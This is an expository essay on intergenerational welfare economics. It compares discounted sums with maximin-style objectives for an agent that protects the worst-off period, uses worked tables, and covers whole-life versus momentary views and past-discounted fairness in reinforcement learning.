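# Welfare over time for an agent that protects the worst-off period

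## Utility streams, stakeholders and an agent's objective

Intergenerational welfare economics studies how to rank policies whose effects fall on people living at different times. A dam, a pension law or a carbon tax makes some years better and others worse, so choosing among such policies requires a rule for weighing the years against each other. The usual rule adds up welfare over time and gives later years less weight. A rival family of rules gives priority to raising the lowest level of welfare. The philosopher John Rawls made this approach famous in 1971, when he proposed judging social institutions by the position of their worst-off members. An agent that applies it to time, whether a government, an endowment or a planning program, protects the worst-off period. The agent's objective depends on whether "worst off" means a person, a date or a whole history, and on how much delay matters.

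### A table of people and periods

All these rules start from a table with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each period. Each cell holds one person's welfare at one time. A small table with invented numbers:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Ben | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Column total | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Column minimum | 3 | 2 | 5 |

To rank whole histories, economists usually start by reducing each column to a single number. This gives a utility stream, which is a sequence of welfare levels, one for each period or generation. Adding up each column of the table gives the stream (9, 10, 12), in which period 1 is the worst. Taking each column's minimum instead gives (3, 2, 5), in which period 2 is the worst because Ana does so badly in it. The method used to reduce the columns can therefore determine by itself which period the agent protects.

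Most of the theory begins after this step. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, lets each number represent the average well-being of a generation, assumes that each generation lives for exactly one period, holds population fixed and ignores how resources are distributed within a generation. These assumptions make "period" and "generation" interchangeable, but the two differ for an agent that serves the same two people year after year, and the rows then contain information that the stream omits.

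How a generation's outcome is measured can matter a good deal. Cairns, Del Campo and Martinet (2021), in *Intragenerational Inequality Aversion and Intergenerational Equity*, modelled a rich and a poor country, each living off its own capital, under a planner who wants every generation to do equally well, at the highest level possible. If a generation's outcome is total consumption across the two countries, the planner pushes consumption in the poor country as low as possible, because capital is scarcer there and investment yields more. The poor country catches up sooner, but its first few generations suffer badly. If the outcome also counts inequality within a generation as a loss, the planner demands less sacrifice from the poor country, but the level of welfare that every generation can have falls.

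Collapsing columns first also prevents someone's later gains from offsetting their earlier losses. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, gives an example in which two agents face a task twice. Whoever does it alone bears a cost of 10; if they split it, each bears 8. If we take the higher cost in each round and then add the rounds, splitting comes to 16 and taking turns to 20, so splitting wins. If we reverse the order, adding each agent's costs across rounds before taking the higher total, taking turns wins because it leaves each agent with 10 rather than 16.

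### Discounted sums, minimums and infimums

Discounted utilitarianism ranks streams by the discounted sum of utilities,

u₁ + βu₂ + β²u₃ + β³u₄ + …

where u₁ is welfare in the first period, u₂ in the second, and so on. The discount factor β is a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of welfare shrinks with each period of delay. Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, call this the most popular objective for models without a last period. Many authors multiply the sum by 1 − β, so that a constant stream of 5 scores exactly 5.

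Public debate more often uses the discount rate, r = 1/β − 1, and small changes in it have large effects over long spans. Lauwers reproduces a calculation by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber in which a dollar invested today has to return about $16 after 200 periods to beat consuming it now if the rate is 1.4% (β = 0.9862), and about $206 if the rate is 2.7% (β = 0.9737).

Frank Ramsey, who wrote one of the first formal studies of the subject in 1928, called discounting "ethically indefensible". He still used it in places, because without it the total over an endless future can be infinite for many different plans, so totals can't be used to choose between them. Maximizing an undiscounted sum can also be harsh on whoever comes first. Zuber and Asheim cite calculations by the economist James Mirrlees in which present generations should save up to half their net income for later ones.

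Maximin chooses the option whose lowest welfare level is highest, regardless of total welfare. For finite streams this means comparing minimums, but an endless stream may not have a minimum. Suppose welfare in period t is 1 + 1/t, so that the stream runs 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 and onward. Every generation's welfare is above 1, but each generation is worse off than the one before, so there is no worst-off generation. The stream does have an infimum, the largest number that no term falls below, which is 1. Over endless horizons, "the minimum" nearly always means the infimum. The constant stream 1, 1, 1, … has the same infimum, so maximin treats the two streams as equally good, although every generation is better off in the declining one.

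Chambers (2009), in *Intergenerational equity*, showed that only four numerical rules depend solely on the ordering of welfare levels and also satisfy a weak monotonicity condition and a consistency condition on joining streams together. They are the infimum, the supremum, the lim inf and the lim sup. The last two pick out the lowest and highest levels that the stream keeps approaching forever. Of the four, only the infimum protects a generation wherever it falls in the stream. The lim inf ignores any finite run of disasters, so it gives the stream 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … a score of 1.

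A forest example from Lauwers compares discounting with maximin. Steady cutting gives every generation 0.25 forever. A destructive plan gives the first n generations 0.1 while they hold back, the next n generations 1 while they cut at full capacity, and everyone afterwards 0 because the forest is gone. With β = 0.9 and n = 8, the destructive plan has a discounted score (scaled by 1 − β) of about 0.302, against 0.25 for steady cutting, so an agent that maximises the discounted sum destroys the forest. A maximin agent keeps the forest because the infimum is 0.25 under steady cutting and 0 under the destructive plan.

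### Orders, functions and axioms

The discounted sum and the infimum are both social welfare functions, which give each utility stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. A social welfare order is the more basic object, a complete and transitive ranking of utility streams. A complete ranking compares any two streams. In a transitive ranking, if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

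Every social welfare function produces an order, but not every order can be represented by a function. Leximin is maximin with ties broken by the second-lowest level, then the third-lowest, and so on. If welfare can be any real number, no function represents leximin, even for two people. For each lowest level a, leximin puts (a, a + 1) above (a, a), so a function would have to give the first a higher number than the second. The gaps between these pairs of numbers could not overlap for different values of a, and each gap would contain a fraction. There are uncountably many values of a but only countably many fractions, so no such function exists. This matters in practice because the standard techniques for finding a best policy need a number to maximise, as Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) point out in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*.

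Economists judge these rules by axioms. Finite anonymity expresses equal treatment by requiring that swapping the welfare levels of finitely many generations leave a stream's ranking unchanged. The discounted sum fails this test because, at β = 0.9, moving one unit of welfare from period 1 to period 2 reduces its contribution from 1 to 0.9. The infimum passes because reordering a stream does not change its lower bound. But anonymity is a weak requirement. Dubey and Laguzzi (2021), in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams*, observe that a ranking that declares all streams equally good also satisfies it. Concern for the worse off requires a further axiom, such as the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours a transfer of welfare from a better-off to a worse-off generation as long as the transfer does not reverse which of them is better off.

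The Pareto axioms express efficiency. Under strong Pareto, a stream is better if at least one generation gains and none loses. Under weak Pareto, a stream is better if every generation gains. The discounted sum satisfies both. The infimum satisfies weak Pareto over a finite horizon but not over an infinite one, where the stream 1 + 1/t is better for every generation than a constant stream of 1, yet both have an infimum of 1. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) uses an intermediate version, under which a stream is better if no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. The infimum fails this version more plainly, since (0, 5, 5, 5, …) and (0, 1, 1, 1, …) both score 0. Other rules have similar problems, and the survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (2024) traces the field's impossibility results mainly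 to the tension between Pareto and anonymity.

### What "worst off" takes for granted

Protecting the worst off requires comparing people's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels (Ana is at least as well off under one plan as Ben is under another) from comparisons of units (Ana gains twice as much from switching plans as Ben loses). Maximin requires comparisons of levels, while a utilitarian sum requires comparisons of units.

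Maximin gives the same answer if the same increasing function is applied to everyone's numbers, because the lowest stays lowest. The answer may change if only one person's numbers are rescaled. In period 1 of the table, Ben has 3 and Ana has 6. Tripling Ben's numbers gives him 9, so Ana becomes the one to protect. Who is worst off is therefore a matter of fact only if there is a fact about which scale suits Ben.

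Hall and colleagues examine which rankings a designer can justify from comparisons of welfare levels alone. If the ranking satisfies a Pareto condition, continuity and anonymity, and the ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people fare in those two, then it must be based on the welfare of whoever holds one fixed position, such as the worst off, the median person or the best off. Rawls's choice of the worst-off position needs one more premise, that shifting benefits from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their places, never makes things worse. Hall and colleagues also note that designers rarely observe welfare itself and work with a measured proxy. For maximin, the proxy is good enough if it is the same increasing function of welfare for everyone.

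Once the table includes dates, the agent must also compare Ana's welfare today with Ben's in thirty years. Lauwers explicitly assumes that well-being is "level comparable across generations". Some protective rules require comparable units as well as levels. One example is the sum of per-period minima, which takes the welfare of the worst-off person in each period, discounts it, and adds the results. The agent needs comparable levels to identify the worst-off person in each period, and comparable units to add welfare across periods.

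Whether such comparisons make sense depends on what welfare is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are harder to justify for felt pleasure, which only the person feeling it can observe directly, than for resources or for what people are able to do. Cairns and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring consumption, which doesn't require comparing people's utility. By that measure, however, a sick person and a healthy one with equal consumption are equally well off.

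### From streams to trajectories

A planner in an economics paper chooses from a set of possible utility streams. Agents in the world mostly act, see what happens and act again. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. For the manager of a reservoir, the state is the water level, the action is how much water to release, and the reward measures how well people did that month. Rainfall makes the next water level uncertain. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and following it produces a trajectory, the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the trajectory, which is the discounted utilitarian formula with rewards in place of welfare.

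An agent's objective is a rule for scoring trajectories, such as the return or the trajectory minimum, which is the lowest welfare level reached at any time along a trajectory. Because of chance, one policy can lead to many trajectories, so designers usually average the scores. The return is appealing partly for computational reasons. It equals today's reward plus β times the return from tomorrow onward, which yields a Bellman equation, an equation that gives the value of a state in terms of the current reward and the value of the next state. Computing the trajectory minimum requires a different recursion.

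An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward per step, so whoever specifies it has already combined the stakeholders' payoffs in each period into one number. Hall and colleagues give each stakeholder a separate cost at each step, so each trajectory produces a table of costs by stakeholder and period. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) considers an AI agent that serves the interests of several people, its principals, each with their own discount factor, and defines welfare as the sum of their discounted payoffs. Applying a single discount factor to each period's total payoff can't reproduce that sum. If Ana's factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, a unit of payoff in period 3 counts for 0.81 when it goes to Ana and 0.25 when it goes to Ben.

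### A small economy

A very simple economy is enough to put these rules to work. It begins with a capital stock of 100. Each period the stock multiplies by 1.05, and people divide the resulting output between consumption and saving. Whatever they save is the next period's capital. Writing kₜ for capital and cₜ for consumption in period t,

cₜ + kₜ₊₁ = 1.05 kₜ, with k₁ = 100,

and neither quantity can fall below zero. Consumption stands in for welfare, so a consumption path is a utility stream.

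The first generation has 105 units to divide. If it consumes 5 and saves 100, the second generation faces exactly the same choice, and consumption of 5 can continue for ever. If it consumes nothing, the second generation has 110.25 to divide. If it consumes 10, capital drops to 95. A community that insists on 10 every period manages it fourteen times, has about 2.1 left for the fifteenth generation, and leaves nothing for anyone after that. All the possible paths satisfy a single budget,

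c₁/1.05 + c₂/1.05² + c₃/1.05³ + … ≤ 100,

which says that a unit given up today buys 1.05 units next period, or about 11.5 units fifty periods on.

The constant 5% return is a simplification. In the model of Cairns and colleagues, extra capital adds less and less to output, and output has a ceiling. With a constant return, early sacrifice can always make later generations richer, however rich they already are, which sharpens the conflict between periods. With a second stakeholder, the path becomes a table again, with an entry for each person in each period. Total consumption of 5 in every period could mean that Ana and Ben always get 2.5 each, or that Ana gets all 5 in odd periods and Ben gets all 5 in even ones.

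## Four objectives that all protect the worst off, and why they disagree

When Ana and Ben take turns consuming all 5 units, one of them goes without in every period, but over many periods they do about equally well. Someone who wants to protect the worst off might object to this or accept it, because "protecting the worst off" can mean at least four different objectives. An agent can calculate them as follows, where uᵢₜ is the welfare of person i in period t.

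- Sum of per-period minima: add up each period's lowest welfare, discounted, Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹ minᵢ uᵢₜ.
- Smallest lifetime sum: add up each person's discounted welfare over all periods, then take the lowest of these sums, minᵢ Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹ uᵢₜ.
- Trajectory minimum: take the lowest level that anyone reaches in any period, minᵢ minₜ uᵢₜ.
- Lowest period total: add up everyone's welfare within each period, then take the worst period, minₜ Σᵢ uᵢₜ.

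Three invented plans for two people and two periods, with a discount factor of 0.9, are enough to make all four disagree.

| | Period 1 (Ana, Ben) | Period 2 (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Plan B | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Plan C | 9, 9 | 1, 1 |

| Objective | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of per-period minima | 0 | 7.6 | 9.9 | C, B, A |
| Smallest lifetime sum | 9 | 7.6 | 9.9 | C, A, B |
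| Trajectory minimum | 0 | 4 | 1 | B, C, A |
| Lowest period total | 10 | 8 | 2 | A, B, C |

Plan A's smallest lifetime sum is 9 because Ben waits a period for his 10, while Ana gets hers immediately. No two rows rank the plans the same way, and each plan comes first in at least one row and last in at least one.

Discounting explains little of the disagreement between the objectives. Without it (β = 1), the only change in the rankings is that plans A and C tie at 10 on the smallest lifetime sum. Heavy discounting removes one of the disagreements. If β is below two-thirds, Ben's later turn is discounted so much that plan A falls behind plan B on the smallest lifetime sum, which then ranks the plans in the same order as the sum of per-period minima.

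An agent that maximises the lowest period total doesn't protect any particular person. It chooses Plan A because each period has 10 units, even though one person holds all of them. Economists can still arrive at this objective quite easily. If each generation's number is its average well-being, as in Lauwers, applying maximin to the stream protects the worst period regardless of how well-being is distributed within it.

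Plan C raises a different problem because both people do very well in period 1 and then very badly in period 2. Under either of the objectives that add across periods, a good enough first period can make up for any bad second period. If period 2 left both people at 0 instead of 1, plan C would still beat plan B on the sum of per-period minima as long as period 1 gave each of them more than 7.6. If period 2 left them at −20, period 1 would need to give each of them more than 25.6. Under the trajectory minimum, no first-period level would be high enough. The drawback, as with the infimum, is that gains above the lowest level don't count.

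### How the scores bound one another

The sum of per-period minima can never exceed the smallest lifetime sum. To prove it, write mₜ for the lowest welfare in period t. Everyone has at least mₜ in that period, so for any person i,

mₜ ≤ uᵢₜ for every t, and therefore Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹mₜ ≤ Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹uᵢₜ.

The left side is the sum of per-period minima and the right side is person i's lifetime sum. Since the inequality holds for everyone, it holds for the person with the smallest lifetime sum. The two scores are equal only if the same person is worst off, alone or tied, in every period, as in plans B and C. In plan A the scores are 0 and 9, because Ana and Ben trade places as the worst off.

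A second inequality connects sums with the trajectory minimum. Over an endless horizon, multiplying a discounted sum by 1 − β turns it into a weighted average, because the weights (1 − β)βᵗ⁻¹ add up to 1. An average can't be lower than the lowest thing in it. So if a stream never falls below m,

(1 − β) Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹uₜ ≥ (1 − β) Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹m = m,

with equality only when the stream is constant. For two periods the right divisor is 1 + β, here 1.9. Each person's stream in plan C then averages about 5.2, well above its lowest level of 1, while in plan B the average and the minimum are both 4.

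By these inequalities, the trajectory minimum is at most the normalised sum of per-period minima, which is at most the normalised smallest lifetime sum. An agent that keeps everyone at 4 or above in every period therefore also gives everyone a discounted lifetime average of at least 4. It also keeps each period's total to at least 4 times the number of people. A high discounted average doesn't guarantee a high minimum, and the later a disaster comes, the less it lowers the average. If someone has 0 in the twentieth period and 10 in every other, their normalised sum at β = 0.9 is still about 9.86. If the bad period is the fiftieth instead, the sum is about 9.99, though the trajectory minimum is 0 in both cases.

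### Discounting inside the minimum

The trajectory minimum as defined above gives every period equal standing. A designer who thinks the future should count for less might be tempted to discount each period's welfare first and then take the minimum,

minₜ βᵗ⁻¹uₜ.

The effect is close to the opposite of what discounting usually does. In Gonçalo Fonseca's essay *Intertemporal Justice*, a father and son share a cake. A slice is worth 100 units to either of them, but the father counts his son's enjoyment at only 80. He keeps the whole cake if he maximises the sum. If he instead maximises the smaller of the two values, as he counts them, he gives his son five-ninths of the cake, because the son's slices count for less and it takes more of them to make the two values equal.

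Over an endless horizon, the same discounting makes the objective useless for comparing steady streams. At β = 0.9, a steady stream of 5 becomes 5, 4.5, 4.05 and so on towards zero, so it scores zero, as does a steady stream of 500. Fonseca calls the result "infinite patience", because the lowest term always belongs to some remote descendant and the father passes everything on. To keep the terms from shrinking, welfare has to grow by a factor of 1/β each period for ever, which is about 11% a period in this example.

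The small economy with capital of 100 and a 5% return can't do that. If the agent plans for fifty periods, its best plan gives the first generation about 0.38 units of consumption and the fiftieth about 67, although everyone could have had at least 5. If the horizon is endless, no feasible plan scores above zero. "Infinite patience" then doesn't quite describe the agent, because it is indifferent between saving for remote descendants and letting the first generation consume the entire stock, which both score zero. With a milder discount factor of 0.96, the required growth is about 4.2%, which the economy can sustain, but the first generation gets only 0.83, and the forty-fifth is the first to reach 5.

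For losses, the effect reverses. Multiplying a negative number by a positive number less than 1 brings it closer to zero, so distant harms count for less and the worst term tends to be an early one. At β = 0.9, a loss of 100 in period 50 counts as only about −0.57 in the minimum, so an agent would accept it to avoid a loss of 1 today.

Whether the agent focuses on the present or the far future therefore depends on where zero is set. If everyone has 5 for ever, measured from bare survival, the discounted terms are 5, 4.5, 4.05, …, and the lowest are far in the future. If the same lives are measured from a comfortable standard of 10, the terms are −5, −4.5, −4.05, …, and the lowest is today's. An undiscounted minimum picks out the same period wherever zero is set. For most purposes this seems a good reason to keep the discount factor out of the minimum over time. Fonseca also describes a minimum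 over starting dates of discounted sums, under which a steady positive stream does keep a positive score.

### Whole lives or moments

If the value of a life is its discounted sum of welfare, Ana and Ben both have better lives under plan A (10 and 9) than under plan B (7.6 each). An agent that maximises the sum of per-period minima still chooses plan B. Whether this is a mistake depends on who or what has the claim to protection.

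Philosophers of distributive justice have often taken the unit of comparison to be a person's whole life. In Thomas Nagel's 1977 lecture *The Justification of Equality*, the units are "individual human lives". Nagel reads Rawls as also identifying the worst-off group by its members' overall life prospects rather than their current prosperity.

Whether welfare is measured at a moment or over a whole life affects a good deal of policy. *Well-being, Inequality and Time* (Adler 2007) gives the example of old people, who tend to have low current incomes, poor health and little company. They are a disadvantaged group at a given moment, but they are relatively rich in lifetime welfare simply because they have already had so many years of it. The choice also affects whether a tax counts as progressive, and whether an anti-poverty programme should aim at people who are poor for a year or people who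 are poor for decades.

The main challenge to the whole-life answer comes from the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, whose *Equality and Time* (1989) considers a society with great inequality at any given time. On what he calls the complete lives view, this need not be unjust, since people's lives may be equally good overall, as Ana's and Ben's nearly are in plan A. Someone who still objects to the inequality might prefer the "simultaneous segments view", on which we measure inequality at each time and minimise the sum.

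Awkwardly, as McKerlie points out, that view doesn't compensate anyone for past inequality. Suppose period 1 went as in plan A, with 10 for Ana and 0 for Ben, and there are 10 units to divide in period 2. Minimising inequality in period 2 means giving each 5, so Ana finishes with 15 and Ben with 5 (undiscounted). The complete lives view gives Ben all 10 units instead.

Inequality and the position of the worst off are separate concerns. Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, argues that maximin isn't really an egalitarian principle, because it concerns how well the worst off do and not how they do relative to others. It would allow a vast increase in inequality to make the worst off very slightly better off. Plans B and C are both perfectly equal in every period, so the simultaneous segments view doesn't rank either above the other, but all four worst-off scores do. McKerlie (2001), in *Dimensions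 of Equality*, concludes that priority for people who are badly off at particular times is easier to defend than equality between people at particular times. An agent that protects the worst-off moment needs only the priority view.

The fullest recent defence of evaluating whole lives is Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*. One of his arguments concerns efficiency. Suppose Sarah and Trevon can each have welfare of 10 in one period and 20 in the next, or 13 in both. If a life's welfare is the sum of its periods, the first option gives each of them a better life, with a total of 30 rather than 26. But someone who gives enough extra weight to low moments will choose the second, and so will an agent that maximises the trajectory minimum. That choice gives both of them worse lives and benefits nobody else.

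Hall and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation of a bus operator with 13 buses who divides the spare ones between a city and a suburb over seven days. They applied maximin either to each day's benefits or to the week's. One objective protected the worse-off zone each day, whatever the demand turned out to be. It was Pareto-dominated in terms of the benefits each zone had accumulated by the end of the week, meaning that other versions gave at least one zone more and neither less.

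Adler's second argument appeals to the separateness of persons, the idea that a loss to one person isn't compensated by a gain to someone else. Suppose we can take 2 units from Keith now, when he has 6, and turn them into 3 units for someone who has 4. If the recipient is Keith himself next year, this is ordinary prudence. If it is Jarrell, Keith loses and Jarrell gains. A rule based only on the levels of moments has to treat the two cases alike. It also ignores how Keith's and Jarrell's lives have gone otherwise, which most people would want to know before deciding whether the transfer to Jarrell was fair.

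His third argument is that much of what makes a life go well doesn't happen at a moment. Adler imagines Ahmed, who at a certain time is adopting one goal in one possible world and working towards a different goal in another. We can't say in which world he is better off at that time without knowing whether he later achieves either goal. We could let the later facts count, but then a pianist's triumphant concert would make her better off during the weeks of dreary practice, which seems odd. It would also mean her practice involved no sacrifice.

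If this is right, then for some kinds of welfare we can't fill in the individual cells of a table of people and periods. As Adler accepts, the argument doesn't apply to every kind of welfare, because pain and pleasure occur at particular times. It is most damaging to momentary objectives when welfare includes achievement, knowledge or friendship, and least when it means something like physical comfort.

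The case for moments is also strongest for pain. One of McKerlie's examples, which Adler discusses, is a person who thinks relieving intense suffering is more important than achieving a larger reduction in mild suffering at another time in their life. Only one person is involved, so comparing whole lives can't explain this judgment. In another example, immigrant shopkeepers in a poor neighbourhood suffered terribly in the countries they came from and are now modestly well off, while their native-born neighbours are poor. The shopkeepers may well have had the worse lives, but McKerlie still thinks that someone concerned with poverty should help the neighbours, who are poor now.

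Adler replies that a whole-life view can often lead to the same choice, because pain and money don't translate into welfare at a constant rate. In one of his tables, a person's welfare in each period is the sum of the square roots of two goods. Kim has 9 units of one good and Leia has 25. Giving Kim 10 more units raises her welfare by 1.36, while giving Leia 15 more raises hers by 1.32, so the smaller gift to Kim is better. Likewise, reducing severe pain may add more to a life than reducing mild pain by a larger amount on some scale of intensity.

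This works well against the examples as McKerlie gives them, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. The numbers in plans A, B and C are welfare levels, so they already include any diminishing returns. Someone who objects to Ben's 0 in the first period, knowing that 0 is his welfare and that 10 is coming, has an objection that the square roots can't capture.

Derek Parfit raises a different worry. The links of memory, character and intention between a child and the adult they become may be so weak that benefits to the adult hardly compensate the child. If so, the separateness of persons looks like a matter of degree, and distant parts of one life resemble different people. Adler gives two replies. First, a person can recognise events in a distant part of their life as their own even if they feel no connection with them, and this capacity is what matters for compensation. Second, if disunity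 is bad for someone, we can count it as a reduction in the value of their whole life. The second reply requires some way of scoring the unity of a life, which an agent with a reward for each period normally lacks.

Not every creature can recognise compensation. Adler describes a farmer who is short of feed and has two cows, Harry and Iris. One of them must go hungry this week, and Iris has gone hungry before. With people, that history would give Iris a stronger claim. But a cow, so far as we know, has no sense of its own past, so Harry's earlier good meals don't console him now. Adler suggests that the farmer should treat this choice exactly as he would treat the choice of whether a single cow goes hungry this week or next. The right unit may therefore depend on whose welfare the table records.

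There is also a practical reason to consider welfare at each moment. Hall and colleagues note that in managing electricity, an objective based on each household's total over a day can lead the operator to leave one household without grid power for a while and make it up to them later. The result may be better for everyone, but the operator then has to answer "why are my lights out but my neighbor's are on?"

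### People whose lives overlap

Ana and Ben are both present throughout, but in most real cases people arrive and leave at different times. A comparison of complete lives is then between people who were never at the same stage of life at the same time. Galanis and Veneziani, in *Equality of when?*, distinguish three egalitarian principles for overlapping generations: equality between complete lives, between simultaneous segments of lives, and between corresponding segments (the same stages of different lives).

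For illustration, let each person live for two periods, with 8 units when young and 2 when old.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 2 | | |
| Ben | | 8 | 2 | |
| Cleo | | | 8 | 2 |

Everyone's life adds up to 10, so complete lives are equal. Corresponding segments are equal too, because every young person has 8 and every old person has 2. But whenever two people are alive together, one has four times as much as the other. A steady arrangement of 5 when young and 5 when old would remove that inequality. It would also raise both the sum of per-period minima and the trajectory minimum, and leave the total in each period with two people at 10. But it would lower the smallest lifetime sum, because with β = 0.9 and discounting from birth, a life of 8 and 2 is worth 9.8 and a life of 5 and 5 is worth 9.5. The agent that protects the worst-off life therefore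 chooses 8 and 2, which leaves everyone poorer in old age than 5 and 5 would.

If the agent discounts every life from period 1 rather than from birth, someone born in period 50 who has exactly the same life as Ana gets a lifetime sum of about 0.06 instead of 9.8. Later people then appear worse off just because they are born later, and over an endless succession of lives the smallest lifetime sum is zero. This happens because the discount factor is back inside the minimum. The formula for the smallest lifetime sum works for a fixed group who all begin together, but for successive generations the agent has to discount each life from that person's birth.

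The agent must also decide how to treat people who were alive before it began work. In period 1 there would also be an old person who has 2 units now and whose youth the table leaves out. An agent that counts only what it can still affect will regard this person as very badly off, while one that counts whole lives needs a record of the past.

### How much of the past to remember

Keeping such a record has become a technical problem in the design of systems that allocate things repeatedly, such as taxi rides, vaccines or places in homeless shelters. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, compare three ways of doing it. Each person has a running score Z, and the agent makes the allocation that does most for the lowest score (or for some other measure of welfare). The scores follow the rule

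Zₜ = γZₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where uₜ is what the person gets in this period and γ is a discount factor for the past. If γ = 0, the agent looks only at the present, which Kumar and Yeoh call instantaneous fairness. If γ = 1, it has perfect recall and works with undiscounted totals. Anything in between is past-discounted fairness, and in effect a compromise between moments and lives.

In the paper's first example, an agent gives Alice and Bob one item each in every round, a cake or a donut. Alice gets 0.2 from the cake and 0.5 from the donut, and Bob gets 0.3 and 0.5. An agent with no memory gives Alice the donut each time, because the lower of the two payoffs is then 0.3 instead of 0.2. After ten rounds Alice has 5 and Bob has 3. An agent that remembers every round gives Alice the donut three times in every five, and after ten rounds each of them has 3.8. Evening out their payoffs lowers the combined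 total from 8 to 7.6.

Their second example is less favourable to perfect recall. Alice is alone for the first ten rounds, and Bob joins in the eleventh. Under perfect recall, Bob may get nearly everything until he catches up, and Kumar and Yeoh think this could be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from him while he was away. As a rough illustration, suppose that each round brings one item worth 0.5 and that Alice got the first ten. With perfect recall, Bob gets the next ten. With γ = 0.9, Alice's score is about 3.3 instead of 5 when Bob arrives and shrinks while she waits, so Bob gets only the next five.

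A defender of whole lives can accept that perfect recall goes wrong here and still take lives as the unit. On this view, the error is that the agent counts Bob's welfare before round 11 as zero, although he presumably had a life before then. The agent records only the welfare it has handed out, which is a small part of anyone's lifetime total. Forgetting reduces this error but doesn't correct it.

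The main argument of Kumar and Yeoh is about computation. In a Markov decision process, an agent that cares about the past must have its running scores as part of the state. If nobody can get more than u_max in a period, a perfect-recall score can reach (t + 1)u_max after t + 1 periods, and it has no upper limit as time goes on. A past-discounted score can't exceed

u_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = u_max/(1 − γ),

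however long the process runs. With u_max = 1 and γ = 0.9 the limit is 10. If we record scores to the nearest tenth, that means about 100 possible values per person, against about 100,000 for perfect recall after 10,000 periods. Averages don't help much, because to update a running average exactly the agent has to know how many periods have passed, and that number also grows without limit. A past-discounted average avoids this, since its denominator never exceeds 1/(1 − γ).

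The bound does not depend on the horizon, but it grows with the number of people. With ten people and 100 possible values for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations. That is far fewer than the 10⁵⁰ for perfect recall, but still too many for any agent to visit.

Kumar and Yeoh tested the idea in simulations with ten people and two indivisible items per period. How much each person would gain from an item varied randomly, but two people nearly always stood to gain a lot, so an agent maximizing only efficiency would keep favoring them. They trained a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for a million steps, on episodes of 100 to 10,000 periods, and repeated each set-up ten times. Agents without memory produced high inequality at every episode length. Agents with perfect recall did well on episodes of up to 500 periods but worse on longer ones, and at 10,000 periods they did no better than agents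 without memory. Past-discounted agents still learned to keep inequality low. How much memory they needed depended on the goal. Maximin required a γ of about 0.99, which is equivalent to weighing the last 100 periods equally. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's scores together, required only 0.9, apparently because nearly every allocation changes the product while few change the minimum.

This is good evidence that raw running totals are hard to learn from, but weaker evidence that long memory itself is the obstacle. A million steps make only 100 episodes of 10,000 periods, and all the agents in the experiment worked with totals. If the designer knows the length of an episode, dividing the totals by it would keep them within fixed limits without losing information. An agent that runs indefinitely has no episode length to divide by, so the case for discounting the past is stronger there.

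Discounting the past also changes what counts as correcting a past inequality. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two lecturers who have taught 8.5 and 3.5 courses over four semesters. With three courses to assign, an even split leaves the gap at 5, while giving all three to the second lecturer cuts it to 2. If the department splits the work evenly from now on, the paper's past-discounted fairness score, which is 1 when loads are equal, reaches 0.99 after 2 semesters with a discount factor of 0.25, after 5 with a factor of 0.5, and after 26 with a factor of 0.9. In each case, the first lecturer has still taught five more courses than the second.

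## Maximising the worst-off period

If each generation is one person who lives for one period, three of the four objectives become the same rule, because the smallest lifetime sum (discounted from birth), the trajectory minimum and the lowest period total all equal the welfare of the worst-off generation. The fourth, the sum of per-period minima, becomes discounted utilitarianism. Economists usually study maximin between generations in this setting, where the main question is how much each generation should save for the next.

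Rawls, whose name economists often attach to maximin, asked which principles people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. He gave priority to the worst off partly because people must be able to keep the agreement in good faith wherever they end up, which is hard for someone at the bottom of a society that sacrifices them for a larger total. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) separates this principle of fairness from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, by which a gambler picks the bet whose worst outcome is best. Someone who finds that rule too cautious for gambling can still accept maximin as a view about what people owe each other.

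### Rawls's refusal to apply maximin to saving

Rawls did not think maximin could settle how much to save. The better off can help the worse off within a generation, but Rawls (1999) points out in *A Theory of Justice* that economic benefits between generations flow only forward, so later people can do nothing for an earlier, poor generation. Applied to saving, maximin would require "either no saving at all or not enough" to build a society in which everyone can exercise the basic liberties. Kant found it disconcerting that early generations carry burdens for the sake of later ones. Rawls replies that the direction of time is a natural fact, and only the way institutions deal with it can be just or unjust.

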